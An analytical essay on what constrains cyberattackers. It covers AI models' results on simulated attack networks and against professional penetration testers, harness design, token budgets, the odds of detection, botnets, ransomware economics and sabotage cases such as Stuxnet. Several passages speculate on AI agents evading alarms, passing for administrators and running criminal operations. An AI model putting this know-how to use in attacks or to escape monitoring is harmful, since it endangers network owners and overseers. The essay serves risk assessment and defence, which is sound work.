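Investigators measure stealth by *dwell time*, the time between a break-in and its discovery. In Mandiant's investigations, the median was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. For espionage it was 122 days. Mandiant attributes the rise to intruders who hide in routers, VPN devices and similar equipment, which usually cannot run security software. Attackers who used BRICKSTORM, malware that runs on such equipment, stayed for nearly 400 days. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discover such a long intrusion, they can no longer tell how the attackers got in.

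A short dwell time doesn't necessarily mean that the defenders were good, because an extortionist ends their own dwell time by demanding money. According to Mandiant, organisations were the first to detect the intrusion in only 52 per cent of cases, up from 43 per cent in 2024. The figures exclude intruders whom nobody has found.

The best-known case of long, quiet access is that of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that breaks into American critical infrastructure. In February 2024 CISA and its partner agencies reported signs that the group had kept access to some victims for at least five years. The group mostly uses valid accounts and the administrative tools already on the system instead of malware. This practice, known as *living off the land*, makes its activity look much like ordinary maintenance.

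The version of the advisory from Australia's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC (2024), describes how the group researches each target extensively before breaking in, fits its methods to that target, and keeps spending resources on maintaining its access and its knowledge of the network. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, called the intrusions found so far "likely the tip of the iceberg" (quoted by the American transport security agency TSA, 2024).

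Volt Typhoon has succeeded more through patience and knowledge of particular networks than through exploits. An AI agent could probably do much of the watching and note-taking more cheaply than a team of people. That would let a state keep quiet access to many more networks, but it would not shorten the five years.

### A simulated company network

The record of human break-ins can't show how much intelligence adds by itself, because the most skilled groups also have the most money, staff and access. Tests of AI models can separate these inputs, at least roughly, because evaluators can give two models the same network, starting access and budget.

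The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a cyber range, an isolated test network, called "The Last Ones". Attacking it takes 32 steps, from a first look around to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview completed 22. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of its ten attempts. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

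A gain of six steps is tiny compared with Mythos Preview's roughly ninetyfold lead over Opus 4.6 in writing exploits for Firefox's JavaScript engine. The later steps may well be harder than the early ones, and an attacker cares most about finishing. Still, a huge improvement at one stage of an attack evidently doesn't carry over fully to the whole attack.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in three. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be due to chance.

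AISI has a second range, "Cooling Tower", which leads to industrial control equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure is weak evidence about its ability with industrial systems. The later version was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

A model that anyone can now download also has this ability. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports on a preliminary test by AISI and its American counterpart. Kimi K3, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, finished "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. Moonshot later released the model's parameters. One success is weak evidence of how often Kimi K3 would succeed, but an attacker who runs it on their own hardware can keep trying.

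#### The trend on shorter tasks

AISI tracks progress with a set of smaller, self-contained hacking tasks. It estimates how long each would take a human expert, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. With 2.5 million tokens per task, that length was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, which is nearly a threefold increase per year. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, which is almost a sixfold increase per year.

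Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. The tasks have become too easy to measure the best models. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, with the longest taking 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

The doubling time is also uncertain because AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. But leaving out any one model changes the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI gets a similar 4.2 months from data on general software tasks by METR, a research non-profit. Progress has clearly been fast, but its speed on networks with many machines is much less clear because two ranges are too few to show a trend.

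### How much a larger budget helps

A model with a larger token budget can try more ideas, recover from more mistakes and follow a plan for longer. Older models gained little from this because they lost track of what they had done and mostly used the extra tokens repeating failures. AISI and the security company Irregular found that this changed with models released from about November 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

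The success rate rises by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubles. If *s* is the success rate and *n* the number of tokens, then

*s* = *c* + *b* × log₂(*n*)

where *b* is the gain per doubling and *c* is a constant. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. A 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so *b* is about 5.4 percentage points. Another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

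This is expensive for an evaluator with hundreds of tasks to run, but not for an attacker with one target. At the limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and less than $60 for the most expensive. Twenty-five times as much would average about $250 per run, with a maximum below $1,500. These prices come from the self-contained tasks, and a run on a whole network could cost more.

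AISI has not found the point at which more tokens stop helping the best models. Mythos Preview was still improving on "The Last Ones" when it reached 100 million tokens. A newer AISI analysis found that the latest models also score higher on the smaller tasks when given 100 million tokens or more.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computing power needs about 25 times as much computing power to run if it is to match the better model. This suggests that using more tokens to make up for a weaker model would be inefficient for an attacker. Larger models also gain more from each token on long, hard tasks, and attacking a network is such a task. The estimate is for AI models in general, so the ratio for hacking could be different.

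Irregular proposes measuring *cost per success*, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In AISI's example, if every attempt uses its whole budget, an attacker needs on average 20 attempts (40 million tokens) to succeed with the small budget, and 3.3 attempts (167 million tokens) with the large one. The small budget is cheaper if the model sometimes solves the task quickly. But it also leads to 19 failures per success instead of about two, and somebody might notice them on a real network.

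### Turning plans into commands

An attacker with a good plan can still fail by typing the wrong commands. Singer and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, two sets of tools. They built 40 virtual networks of 22 to 50 machines, some modelled on real break-ins such as the one at Equifax. The model had five attempts at each network, with 75 minutes per attempt, and succeeded if it captured at least one important machine or data set in any attempt.

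The model succeeded on 3 of the 40 networks when it had a command line and a prompt written with an expert, and on 37 when a software layer called Incalmo was placed between it and the network.

Incalmo lets the model choose from five broad tasks: scan a network, search a machine for information, move to another machine, gain privileges, and copy data out. Ordinary programs then carry out the task, using a library of known exploits. Other parts of Incalmo record what the attack has discovered, suggest routes to machines not yet captured, and maintain connections to captured ones.

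Singer and colleagues examined logs from some of the networks and found that, without this layer, 47 to 90 per cent of what the models tried was irrelevant to the goal, depending on the model. Another 6 to 41 per cent was relevant but used the wrong commands. One failed exploit could end an attack, because the model then never found the machines behind the one it had failed to enter.

Singer and colleagues also removed parts of Incalmo to see which ones mattered, testing ten models on ten of the networks. With all parts in place, the weakest model succeeded on six networks and the best on nine. Small models with Incalmo did far better than large models without it. When they replaced the five broad tasks with 19 narrower actions, no model succeeded on any network. When they removed access to the record and the suggested routes, models succeeded on one to five fewer networks.

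Singer and colleagues conclude that the layer matters more than the size of the model. That is true of the models and networks they tested, but the layer contains a lot of human expertise, including exploits for the flaws in test networks that the same team built. Without exploits that matched those flaws, the model's plans would have failed.

The tools were not enough by themselves either. Singer and colleagues also tried Caldera, an attack program from MITRE with more than 1,000 built-in actions and no language model. It made little progress and often attacked the machine it was running on. The tools need a model to choose the next step, and Sonnet 4 sometimes chose badly even with Incalmo. The three networks it failed on all required a second scan from inside, and it did not seem to account for how a network looks different from different places. It captured every important target on only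 nine networks. On some of the others, it missed targets because it stopped after capturing the first.

Successful runs of the attack took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees. The longest copied the data from all 48 databases in the network modelled on Equifax's.

A very intelligent attacker could probably write attack software of this kind for itself. Guan and colleagues' worm also relied on a harness that people had written, but such software has to be written only once, and every copy of the attacker can then use it. A shortage of good tools would therefore hold back a superintelligent attacker much less than a shortage of access or time.

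### AI agents and professional testers on a real network

Companies hire *penetration testers* to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten such professionals and several AI agents test the computer science network of a large American university. The network had about 8,000 machines in 12 sections and was in use during the test. The professionals and agents all started with an ordinary student's account. The professionals received $2,000 each and had up to ten hours of active work, and Lin and colleagues counted only the first ten hours of the longest-running agents.

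Each valid finding earned between 1 and 8 points for its severity, plus points for technical difficulty. The difficulty points were *D* + *E* for exploiting the flaw but only *D* − 0.2*E* for confirming that it was there, where *D* is the difficulty of finding the flaw and *E* the difficulty of exploiting it. The table shows the three best humans and every AI agent that found anything, ranked among all 15 participants with a score.

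| Place | Participant | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 of 13 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 9 of 11 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 of 8 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Third-best professional | 13 of 13 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 |

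ARTEMIS is the team's own harness. A supervising model assigns work to other models, up to eight at a time in this test, and a separate component checks their findings. The scoring favours difficult exploits, although an easy one would serve a criminal just as well. But ARTEMIS with several models also came second when scored on severity alone.

The table lists GPT-5 with three different harnesses, and its score ranges from 19.4 to 53.2. The harness therefore made a large difference on a real network too. It made almost no difference on a standard set of short hacking puzzles, where GPT-5 solved 48.6 per cent with ARTEMIS and 45.9 per cent with CyAgent. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap between the two ARTEMIS versions to stronger models. That explanation is less certain, because the better version also combined several supervisors and cost three times as much, and each version ran only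 once.

The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about what an average American penetration tester earns, while the one that came seventh cost $18. On these figures, AI was no cheaper than people for near-top work, though all the models date from 2025 and much better ones have appeared since.

Incalmo, running GPT-5, also took part and found nothing. Lin and colleagues report that it got stuck while still mapping the network because its set of tasks was too rigid. It had previously succeeded on 37 of 40 test networks, none with more than 50 machines. Lin and colleagues had little reason to make Incalmo work well, since they were comparing it with their own system, but its complete failure is still a strong reason not to read too much into results from ranges.

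#### Where people did better

ARTEMIS tended to report a flaw and move on, while the best professionals used it to get further into the network. This is a serious weakness in lateral movement. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of one group of Windows machines through a web page for operating them remotely. ARTEMIS had trouble using the page, reported two minor faults in it, and missed the serious one. It also misread the server's reply to failed logins and reported them as successful.

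ARTEMIS's reliance on text commands sometimes helped it. The professionals gave up on an old server because its encryption was too outdated for their browsers to open it, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in. ARTEMIS could also follow several leads at once, while the second-best professional noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that people had found and it had missed. With enough help, it found each of them at least once. It seems to have been able to exploit these flaws already but not to recognise which of thousands of details was worth pursuing, a skill that greater intelligence ought to improve.

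All ten professionals found at least one critical flaw that gave them administrator-level control, although the university scanned its machines every month and had strict rules on repairs. Only two flaws appeared in most reports, and most of the others were each reported by only one or two people. As with flaws in software, so little overlap suggests there were many more to find. An attacker already inside such a network in 2025 did not need superhuman ability to gain control of some of its machines.

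### Alarms and defenders

AISI's ranges have no active defenders, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty for a model. Singer and colleagues' networks had no defenders either. The university had real defenders, but they knew about the test and manually approved suspicious actions they would otherwise have blocked. Nobody knows how many participants would have got as far without those approvals.

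The omission could matter a great deal, because small risks of detection add up over a long attack. If each step independently has the same chance *d* of alerting the defenders, the chance of completing all 32 steps of "The Last Ones" unnoticed is (1 − *d*)³².

| Chance of an alert per step | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 72% |
| 2% | 52% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 3% |

The true odds for a present-day agent could be worse, since one step may take many commands. In one of Singer and colleagues' runs without Incalmo, the model issued 108 commands. A more intelligent attacker could improve the odds by finding a shorter route or by making each step look more normal. With a 5 per cent risk per step, halving the number of steps would raise the chance of success from 19 to 44 per cent.

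However, an alert doesn't stop an attacker unless someone acts on it. If an agent can copy out every database in 54 minutes, defenders who take two hours to look at an alert will be too late. Speed can therefore replace stealth for an attacker who wants to steal or encrypt data and leave, but not for one who wants to stay in the network for five years.

AISI has run one exercise with detection systems switched on. In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, its staff spent two weeks using several AI models to attack a copy of their own research platform, which had the same detection systems as the original. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. One model found a route that exploited a misconfiguration in five separate steps, for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought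 a routine review would probably have missed it.

The platform's basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the agents' activity. A more advanced one flagged some of it, including unexpected traffic and repeated attempts to take on other accounts' permissions. AISI describes no attempt to shut the agents out, so the exercise tested detection but not response. It also covered only one platform, whose owners are unusually expert.

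The advanced system caught the agents partly because they kept trying things. Extra tokens allow more attempts, so on a well-monitored network a larger budget may also increase the risk of discovery. A more intelligent attacker could succeed with fewer attempts, and might look up the alarm system and work around it. But to pass for an administrator, it has to know what that network's administrators normally do. It can learn some of this in minutes from logs and old messages, if it can access them. It has to learn the rest by watching, and however intelligent it is, it needs a month to observe a job that runs once a month.

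## Servers, hijacked devices, staff and money

In tests so far, AI agents attacked from computers that the evaluators had paid for. They did not have to hide the attack's origin, keep servers running for months, or turn stolen data into money. Real attackers have to do at least some of this, and much of it depends on steady work and other people's equipment.

### What a state cyber force needs

More than 40 states have publicly set up military cyber commands. Smeets (2022) argues in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* that few people appreciate how much time and money an effective command takes. The essay summarises his book *No Shortcuts*, which sorts the requirements into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation.

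Smeets puts people first among the things a cyber force needs. Besides those who find flaws, write tools and operate them, it needs testers, system administrators, and assistants who register accounts or buy from private companies. It also needs analysts to make sense of stolen material, and others who know the target's country well enough to predict how people there will react. Strategists help choose targets, and lawyers review the plans.

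Some of these staff, such as lawyers and press officers, are needed because the attacker is a government. A criminal gang doesn't need them, and neither would an AI system acting on its own. Most of the other jobs are desk work that AI could plausibly do. The clearest exception is work that must be done in person, such as that of the Dutch agent who posed as a mechanic to help with the Stuxnet attack.

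Smeets thinks people exaggerate the importance of zero-days. He quotes Rob Joyce, who then ran the NSA's hacking unit, as saying that on any large network "persistence and focus will get you in" without zero-days. He also cites security expert Dan Geer's view that finding a flaw is easier than knowing what conditions a tool will run under on the target's machines and how it should handle them.

Attackers use two kinds of infrastructure. Control infrastructure, such as servers, web domains and email addresses, is used directly in an operation and usually abandoned if the operation fails. Preparatory infrastructure, such as test networks and databases of possible targets, lasts much longer. The British spy agency GCHQ, for example, keeps a database of computers used by network engineers around the world, because those engineers have access to many other systems. GCHQ broke into the Belgian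 telephone company Belgacom in stages in 2010 and 2011, going deeper each time.

According to a review from American University, Smeets expects governments under strong legal limits to prefer operations tailored to one target, which require detailed knowledge of the target's system, custom tools and care to avoid collateral damage. An attacker that doesn't mind collateral damage can skip some of that preparation.

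### Five classes of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, sorts attacks into five classes by the resources the attacker can commit to a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions. The staff numbers and budgets below are rough upper limits.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure at the start |
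|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 1 | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| Lone professional | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal |
| Criminal syndicate | 10 | Several months | $1 million | Major |
| Leading state service | 100 | A year | $10 million | Vast, with state help such as legal cover |
| Top-priority state operation | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | State-level, with access built up over decades |

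The most capable states can run operations of the fourth class more than 100 times a year, but only a handful of the fifth.

These budgets could be mostly wages. If "several days" means five days, "several weeks" four weeks, "several months" four months and "years" three years, the budget for every class works out at between about $200 and $1,300 per person per working day. An American penetration tester earns roughly $470 a day, which is within that range. An attacker with plenty of cheap AI labour could therefore move up several classes in both staff and budget.

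AI labour was not especially cheap in the 2025 test on the university network. But an attacker can start a thousand copies of an agent in an afternoon, whereas a state needs years to recruit and train a thousand specialists.

The items in the last column are harder to obtain through labour, and the budgets leave them out. RAND notes that a state that has already built its tools and servers pays far less for one more attack than the full cost of developing them. As hints of what states invest beforehand, it reports that the US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020 and that North Korea allegedly spends between $400 million and $800 million.

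### Servers and relays

Connecting directly to a victim would show investigators where to look, so most intruders pass their traffic through relays. The victim then sees only the last machine in the chain. Smeets reports that Fancy Bear, a Russian group, spent more than $95,000 on the infrastructure it used against people involved in the 2016 US presidential election. That is a trivial sum for a state, but more than nine times the whole budget of RAND's lone professional. Some organisations run operations solely to capture legitimate web servers for use in later ones.

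Home connections make particularly good relays because a website cannot easily tell a criminal's traffic from the household's own. From 2014 to 2022, a service called 911 S5 rented such connections to criminals. The US Justice Department said in 2024 that the man it accused of running the service had managed it through about 150 servers and earned roughly $99 million. A modest number of servers can therefore manage a very large number of home connections, as long as someone keeps paying for the servers and replacing the ones that defenders find.

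Servers also leave traces. Unit 42 noticed that the machines at a few addresses Kimwolf used all presented the same identifying key, and a search for that key turned up 22 addresses. In the autumn of 2025, Kimwolf's devices looked up its control domains so often that the domains spent weeks at the top of the internet company Cloudflare's list of most requested domains, ahead of Google and Apple (Krebs on Security, 2026).

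A more careful attacker could have avoided both mistakes by giving each server its own key, which takes almost no effort, and having devices check in less often. But two million devices that depend on commands must still connect somewhere to get them, and checking in less often delays their response.

### Hijacked devices and how to count them

Botnets supply relays and bandwidth in bulk. The four below are among the largest of recent years, but their sizes were measured in different ways.

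| Botnet | Reported size | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Aisuru | Nearly 200,000 devices a day in September 2025 | Record floods of traffic |
| Kimwolf | Just over 2 million devices | Floods, renting out home connections, paid app installs |
| BadBox 2.0 | Over 10 million devices | Advertising fraud, renting out home connections |
| 911 S5 | Over 19 million internet addresses | Renting out home connections, which customers used for fraud |

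The Aisuru figure comes from the network company Lumen, as reported in Clubic's *Comment ces chercheurs tentent d'enrayer les botnets Kimwolf et Aisuru*. The Kimwolf estimate comes from Synthient, and the 911 S5 figure from the Justice Department. Google gave the BadBox 2.0 figure when it sued the operators in July 2025. A few months earlier, the security firm HUMAN had counted about a million devices, so the two estimates differ tenfold.

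Counts of internet addresses can greatly overstate the size of a botnet. Stone-Gross and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, showed this in *Your Botnet is My Botnet* (2009), after taking control of Torpig, a botnet that stole bank passwords. Torpig's machines used a fixed rule to choose which web domain to contact next. The team learned the rule and registered the domains before the criminals did, so the machines reported to the team's server for ten days.

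Each copy of Torpig sent an identifier that stayed the same when the machine's internet address changed. During those ten days the team saw 1,247,642 addresses but only about 182,800 machines, nearly seven addresses per machine. Many internet providers give a household a new address every few days or hours, so counting addresses can count one computer many times. It can also count too few, because all the machines in an office may share a single address. The team found that counting addresses over one hour gave a good estimate of how many machines were online, since few addresses change within an hour.

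Kimwolf has a similar ratio of addresses to devices. SecurityWeek reports that Synthient saw about 12 million addresses a week but cautiously estimated just over two million devices. XLab, a Chinese security firm, saw 2.7 million addresses in total and estimated at least 1.8 million devices. Even a correct count of devices overstates how many the operator can use at once, because people live in different time zones and switch their television boxes off at night. The 19 million addresses of 911 S5 accumulated over years, so the number of computers behind them was probably far smaller.

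Adding botnets' device counts together is also risky. Unit 42 treats Aisuru and Kimwolf as two programs from the same operators, while Krebs on Security, relying on XLab, thinks different groups ran them. According to Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* (2026), estimates of their combined size range from one to four million devices.

The size of a denial-of-service flood depends on the hijacked devices' combined upload speed. The largest flood of 2025, which Cloudflare linked to the Aisuru botnet, reached 31.4 terabits per second. Spread over one to four million devices, that is between 8 and 31 megabits per second each, about what a home connection can send. Greater intelligence would not make a home connection upload faster, but an attacker can multiply the traffic by bouncing it off other people's servers, or capture better-connected machines.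 Woollacott (2026), in *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control*, names hijacked cloud servers as one reason floods became more intense in 2026.

### Crime as a business

Ransomware earns much more per victim than renting out hijacked television boxes. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated that ransomware victims paid about $814 million in 2024, down from $1.25 billion in 2023. These totals exclude payments that nobody has yet linked to a gang, so Chainalysis tends to raise them later.

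Fewer extortion victims now pay. In the cases handled by Coveware, a firm that negotiates with extortionists, 85 per cent paid in early 2019 and 23 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. Its clients are not a random sample, but a change in who hired it probably doesn't explain so large a fall. Better backups let victims recover without paying, and many have learned that criminals may not delete stolen data even after payment. A more persuasive extortionist might convince some of them to pay, but could do little to make a company pay if it can quickly restore its files.

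North Korea's hackers steal cryptocurrency directly. Chainalysis attributed just over $2 billion in thefts to them in 2025, about three quarters of it from a single attack on the exchange Bybit. If RAND's figures are still roughly right, thefts on that scale bring in at least twice what the country spends on cyber operations. But because so much of the 2025 total came from one attack, the next year's could be very different.

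#### Conti's payroll

The best evidence of how a large gang operates comes from Conti, a Russian-speaking ransomware group. In February 2022, after Conti declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, someone leaked tens of thousands of its internal messages. Krebs found from the messages that Conti had between 65 and just over 100 salaried staff, including programmers, testers and system administrators, and a personnel department that struggled to replace people who left. Conti paid them twice a month, and many earned only $1,000 to $2,000 a month.

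Conti's ordinary staff, a hundred people on $2,000 a month, cost $2.4 million a year. Chainalysis estimates that Conti took at least $180 million from its victims in 2021, so this payroll was little more than one per cent of its income. Replacing those staff with AI, even free AI, would have added little to Conti's profit.

Replacing staff with AI agents might have made the gang safer and easier to run, though. Employees quit, boast, argue about politics and copy the chat logs. Shortly before the leak, a manager told staff that the boss had disappeared and there was no money for wages, and advised them to take two or three months off. A gang of AI agents would avoid these problems, although investigators might find its instructions and logs on a seized server.

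For *Cybercrime is (Often) Boring* (2020), Collier, Clayton and colleagues interviewed people who ran attack-for-hire services and read their forums and chat channels. They found that much of the labour in these businesses is dull and resembles low-level office work, such as keeping servers up, replacing the ones that providers shut down, answering customers' complaints and dealing with payment problems. The pay is poor, and operators who were drawn in by the excitement of hacking get bored and leave. They suggest that the police can exploit this by making the work even more tedious.

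That tactic would fail against an AI agent, because tedious work would not cause it to quit. Maintenance also suits current models because it consists of short tasks that are easy to check, so it may be a more dependable use of AI than writing exploits.

### Turning loot into usable money

In ten days, the Torpig botnet collected the details of 1,660 payment cards and 8,310 accounts at 410 financial institutions. Stone-Gross and colleagues estimated that this data was worth between $83,000 and $8.3 million, depending on black-market prices.

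Florêncio and Herley (2012) argue in *Is Everything We Know About Password Stealing Wrong?* that thieves have enough passwords but too few *mules*. Mules are people who receive stolen money and pass it on. A bank can usually reverse a fraudulent transfer once it notices, so the thief needs a mule to withdraw the money first in a form that no bank can take back. The bank and the police can then find the mule, so few mules last long.

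Criminals who are paid in cryptocurrency don't need a money mule for the first step, because nobody can reverse the payment. But most cryptocurrencies record every transfer publicly, and exchanges freeze money they recognise as stolen. In 2021 the FBI recovered 63.7 of the 75 bitcoins that an American pipeline company had paid to extortionists about a month earlier. North Korea relies heavily on Chinese-language laundering services, and Chainalysis finds that moving the proceeds of a large theft through them typically takes about 45 days.

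These brokers limit an attacker because they charge fees, have limited capacity and may cheat. AI could plan a better route through exchanges and accounts, but the attacker would still need somebody willing to hand over clean money at the end. An attacker that only wants servers needs brokers less, because some hosting companies accept cryptocurrency directly.

### What takedowns achieve

Servers are the easiest resource for defenders to seize and for attackers to replace. Clubic reports that Lumen blocked more than 550 control servers belonging to Aisuru and Kimwolf in four months, but the operators were back within hours each time. In a later version of Kimwolf, they stored the current server addresses in a public blockchain-based directory that no single company could shut down, and added a hidden server as a backup.

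They replaced hijacked devices almost as fast. Krebs on Security reported that after one takedown, Kimwolf grew from almost nothing to two million devices in a couple of days. It spread again through the network of IPIDEA, a Chinese proxy company that advertised more than 100 million home connections.

Kimwolf's operators found it harder to get around the closing of that route. Benjamin Brundage, the student who founded Synthient, warned 11 proxy providers about the weakness in December 2025, and IPIDEA fixed it within days. Krebs on Security (2026) wrote in March that publicizing the flaw had slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but that several other botnets had copied its method and were competing for the same devices.

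When a botnet loses its controller, its devices usually stay vulnerable, and a rival can take them over. Lumen's daily count of Aisuru devices rose from about 50,000 to nearly 200,000 within days in September 2025, just after the US authorities dismantled another botnet, RapperBot. The timing suggests that Aisuru took over many of RapperBot's devices, although the count alone can't prove it.

In March 2026 US authorities seized the servers of the botnets Aisuru, Kimwolf and two others, while police in Canada and Germany acted against the people suspected of running them. The effect on attacks is hard to judge. Woollacott reported six months later that police action had made a difference and that DDoS attacks seemed to have become less frequent but more intense. CNews' *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (2026) reports StormWall's claim that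 the operation brought no improvement in Russia, but StormWall sells protection against such attacks. The U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown*, which announced further seizures in April, acknowledges that attack-for-hire services have kept multiplying in recent years.

Arrests remove operators, who are scarcer than servers. Krebs on Security's sources named two main suspects in the Kimwolf case, a 22-year-old Canadian and a 15-year-old living in Germany. The Record's *Canadian man arrested, charged for running KimWolf DDos botnet* reports that police later arrested the Canadian, who had earlier denied being behind the botnet. If the allegations are right, two people with almost no organisation controlled a very large number of devices. Smeets's long list of staff applies to operations against chosen targets, and a botnet that takes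 any device it can reach needs hardly any of those roles.

Extortion gangs that depend on partners recover less well. In February 2024 an international police operation seized the servers of LockBit, then the most active ransomware group. LockBit had a new website running within five days, but it couldn't regain its partners' trust. The police had published details of those partners and shown that LockBit kept data which victims had paid it to delete. Chainalysis found that payments to LockBit fell by about 79 per cent in the second half of the year.

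After the LockBit takedown, victims' total ransom payments fell by much less than their payments to LockBit, because many of its partners moved to other gangs.

### Human attention

Many people have weak passwords, old software and money in the bank, yet most get through a year without a serious loss. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) offers an explanation. Someone who attacks millions of people has to make a profit on the average person, so an attack that would work well on a few of them may never happen. Security advice usually assumes a different attacker, who studies one person and exploits their weakest point.

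Let *c* be the cost of attacking one person, *p* the chance of success and *v* the money gained from a success. The attack pays only if

*p* × *v* > *c*

Florêncio and Herley give the example of a bank customer who uses their dog's name as a password. Anyone who knows that name can get into the account. But finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs an attacker far more than the few accounts with such passwords are worth.

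Suppose, for illustration, that trying a dog's name as the password opens one account in 1,000, and that each opened account yields $2,000. An attempt then brings in $2 on average. A worker who earns $12 an hour and needs 20 minutes to research each person costs $4 per attempt, so the attacker loses $2 each time. If an AI agent does the same search for ten cents, the attacker gains $1.90 per attempt, or $1.9 million over a million attempts. The attack becomes worthwhile only because the search costs less, since the passwords are no weaker and the agent need not be smarter than the worker.

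The gain would probably shrink as banks noticed the pattern, customers changed their passwords, and other attackers competed for the same accounts. The mules who move the money would also be no cheaper. Even so, many people and small firms have been safe mainly because they were not worth an attacker's time, and cheap AI labour removes that protection.

#### SolarWinds

Spies also have limited attention to give to the networks they can enter. In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in an update to Orion, a network-management program from the American company SolarWinds. About 18,000 organisations installed it. The backdoor waited for up to two weeks, then reported which network it was on, and the operators decided whether to go further. The US government later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies where they had done so, or roughly one in 165 of the organisations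 that installed the update.

Labour was surely part of the reason, because exploring a network, finding the right mailboxes and reading their contents took skilled people weeks or months per victim. AI agents could do much of this for thousands of networks at once, and could read all the stolen mail instead of a sample.

But the spies also had reasons to hold back. Many of the 18,000 were of no interest to them, and every further intrusion risked exposing the whole operation. If each victim they followed up had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of discovering them, they would have had a 90 per cent chance of staying hidden with 109 victims and practically none with 18,000. At one in 10,000, the chances would have been 99 per cent and 17 per cent. One of their chosen targets, the security company FireEye, discovered the backdoor in December 2020. With unlimited free labour, a careful spy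 would have followed up more victims than the Russians did, but nowhere near all of them.

Extortionists have less reason for restraint, since they announce themselves anyway. In July 2021 the gang REvil used a flaw in software from Kaseya, whose customers manage computers for other firms, to encrypt the files of up to 1,500 businesses at once. It then demanded $70 million for a single key that would unlock them all. One likely reason is that the gang had too few people to negotiate with each victim separately. AI agents could have read each victim's accounts, set a ransom the victim could afford and bargained with all of them the same afternoon.

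## From control of computers to physical and economic damage

Malware that encrypts a company's files does harm as soon as it runs. To wreck a machine or cut off a town's electricity, an attacker also has to know what the hijacked computer controls and how that equipment will react. An intruder with administrator rights throughout a power company's network may still not know which switch supplies which town.

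Economic damage depends heavily on how quickly victims recover their computers and data, so the number of infected machines is a poor guide to it. Conficker infected far more computers than NotPetya, but its makers never used it for a major attack, while NotPetya destroyed data.

### Stuxnet

The United States and Israel built the worm Stuxnet to sabotage the centrifuges at Natanz, where Iran enriched uranium. Stuxnet became active only when it found the particular Siemens control systems used at the plant. It then changed the centrifuges' speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. It probably destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges there.

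Writing the worm was a small part of the operation's cost. Halstead and Righetti collected estimates of $3 million to $20 million, in 2005 dollars, for the malware and its exploits. They cite a figure of $1 billion to $2 billion for the whole operation, from the head of the CIA at the time. That total includes spies on the ground and mock centrifuges for testing the worm.

On these figures, the software was at most about 2 per cent of the total cost, and each destroyed centrifuge cost the attackers $1 million to $2 million. The total is one official's claim, and some of the spying would probably have happened anyway. But even if the true total was a tenth of that, getting the software for free would have saved the attackers at most a fifth of their costs.

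*Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, a 2017 International Security policy brief by Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University, explains why the rest was so expensive. Engineers pass on much of what they know about running a plant without writing it down. The attackers needed details such as the settings Iran used to control pressure in its centrifuges, and people do not generally keep such knowledge on computers. Getting it required human spies, and using them is expensive and risky.

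Slayton estimates that Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme by less than three months and probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran. But she adds that both sides valued the programme's fate at far more than either spent, so a determined attacker may be willing to spend more than its victim loses. The high cost of sabotage protects an ordinary factory much better than it protects a target that a rich state badly wants to destroy.

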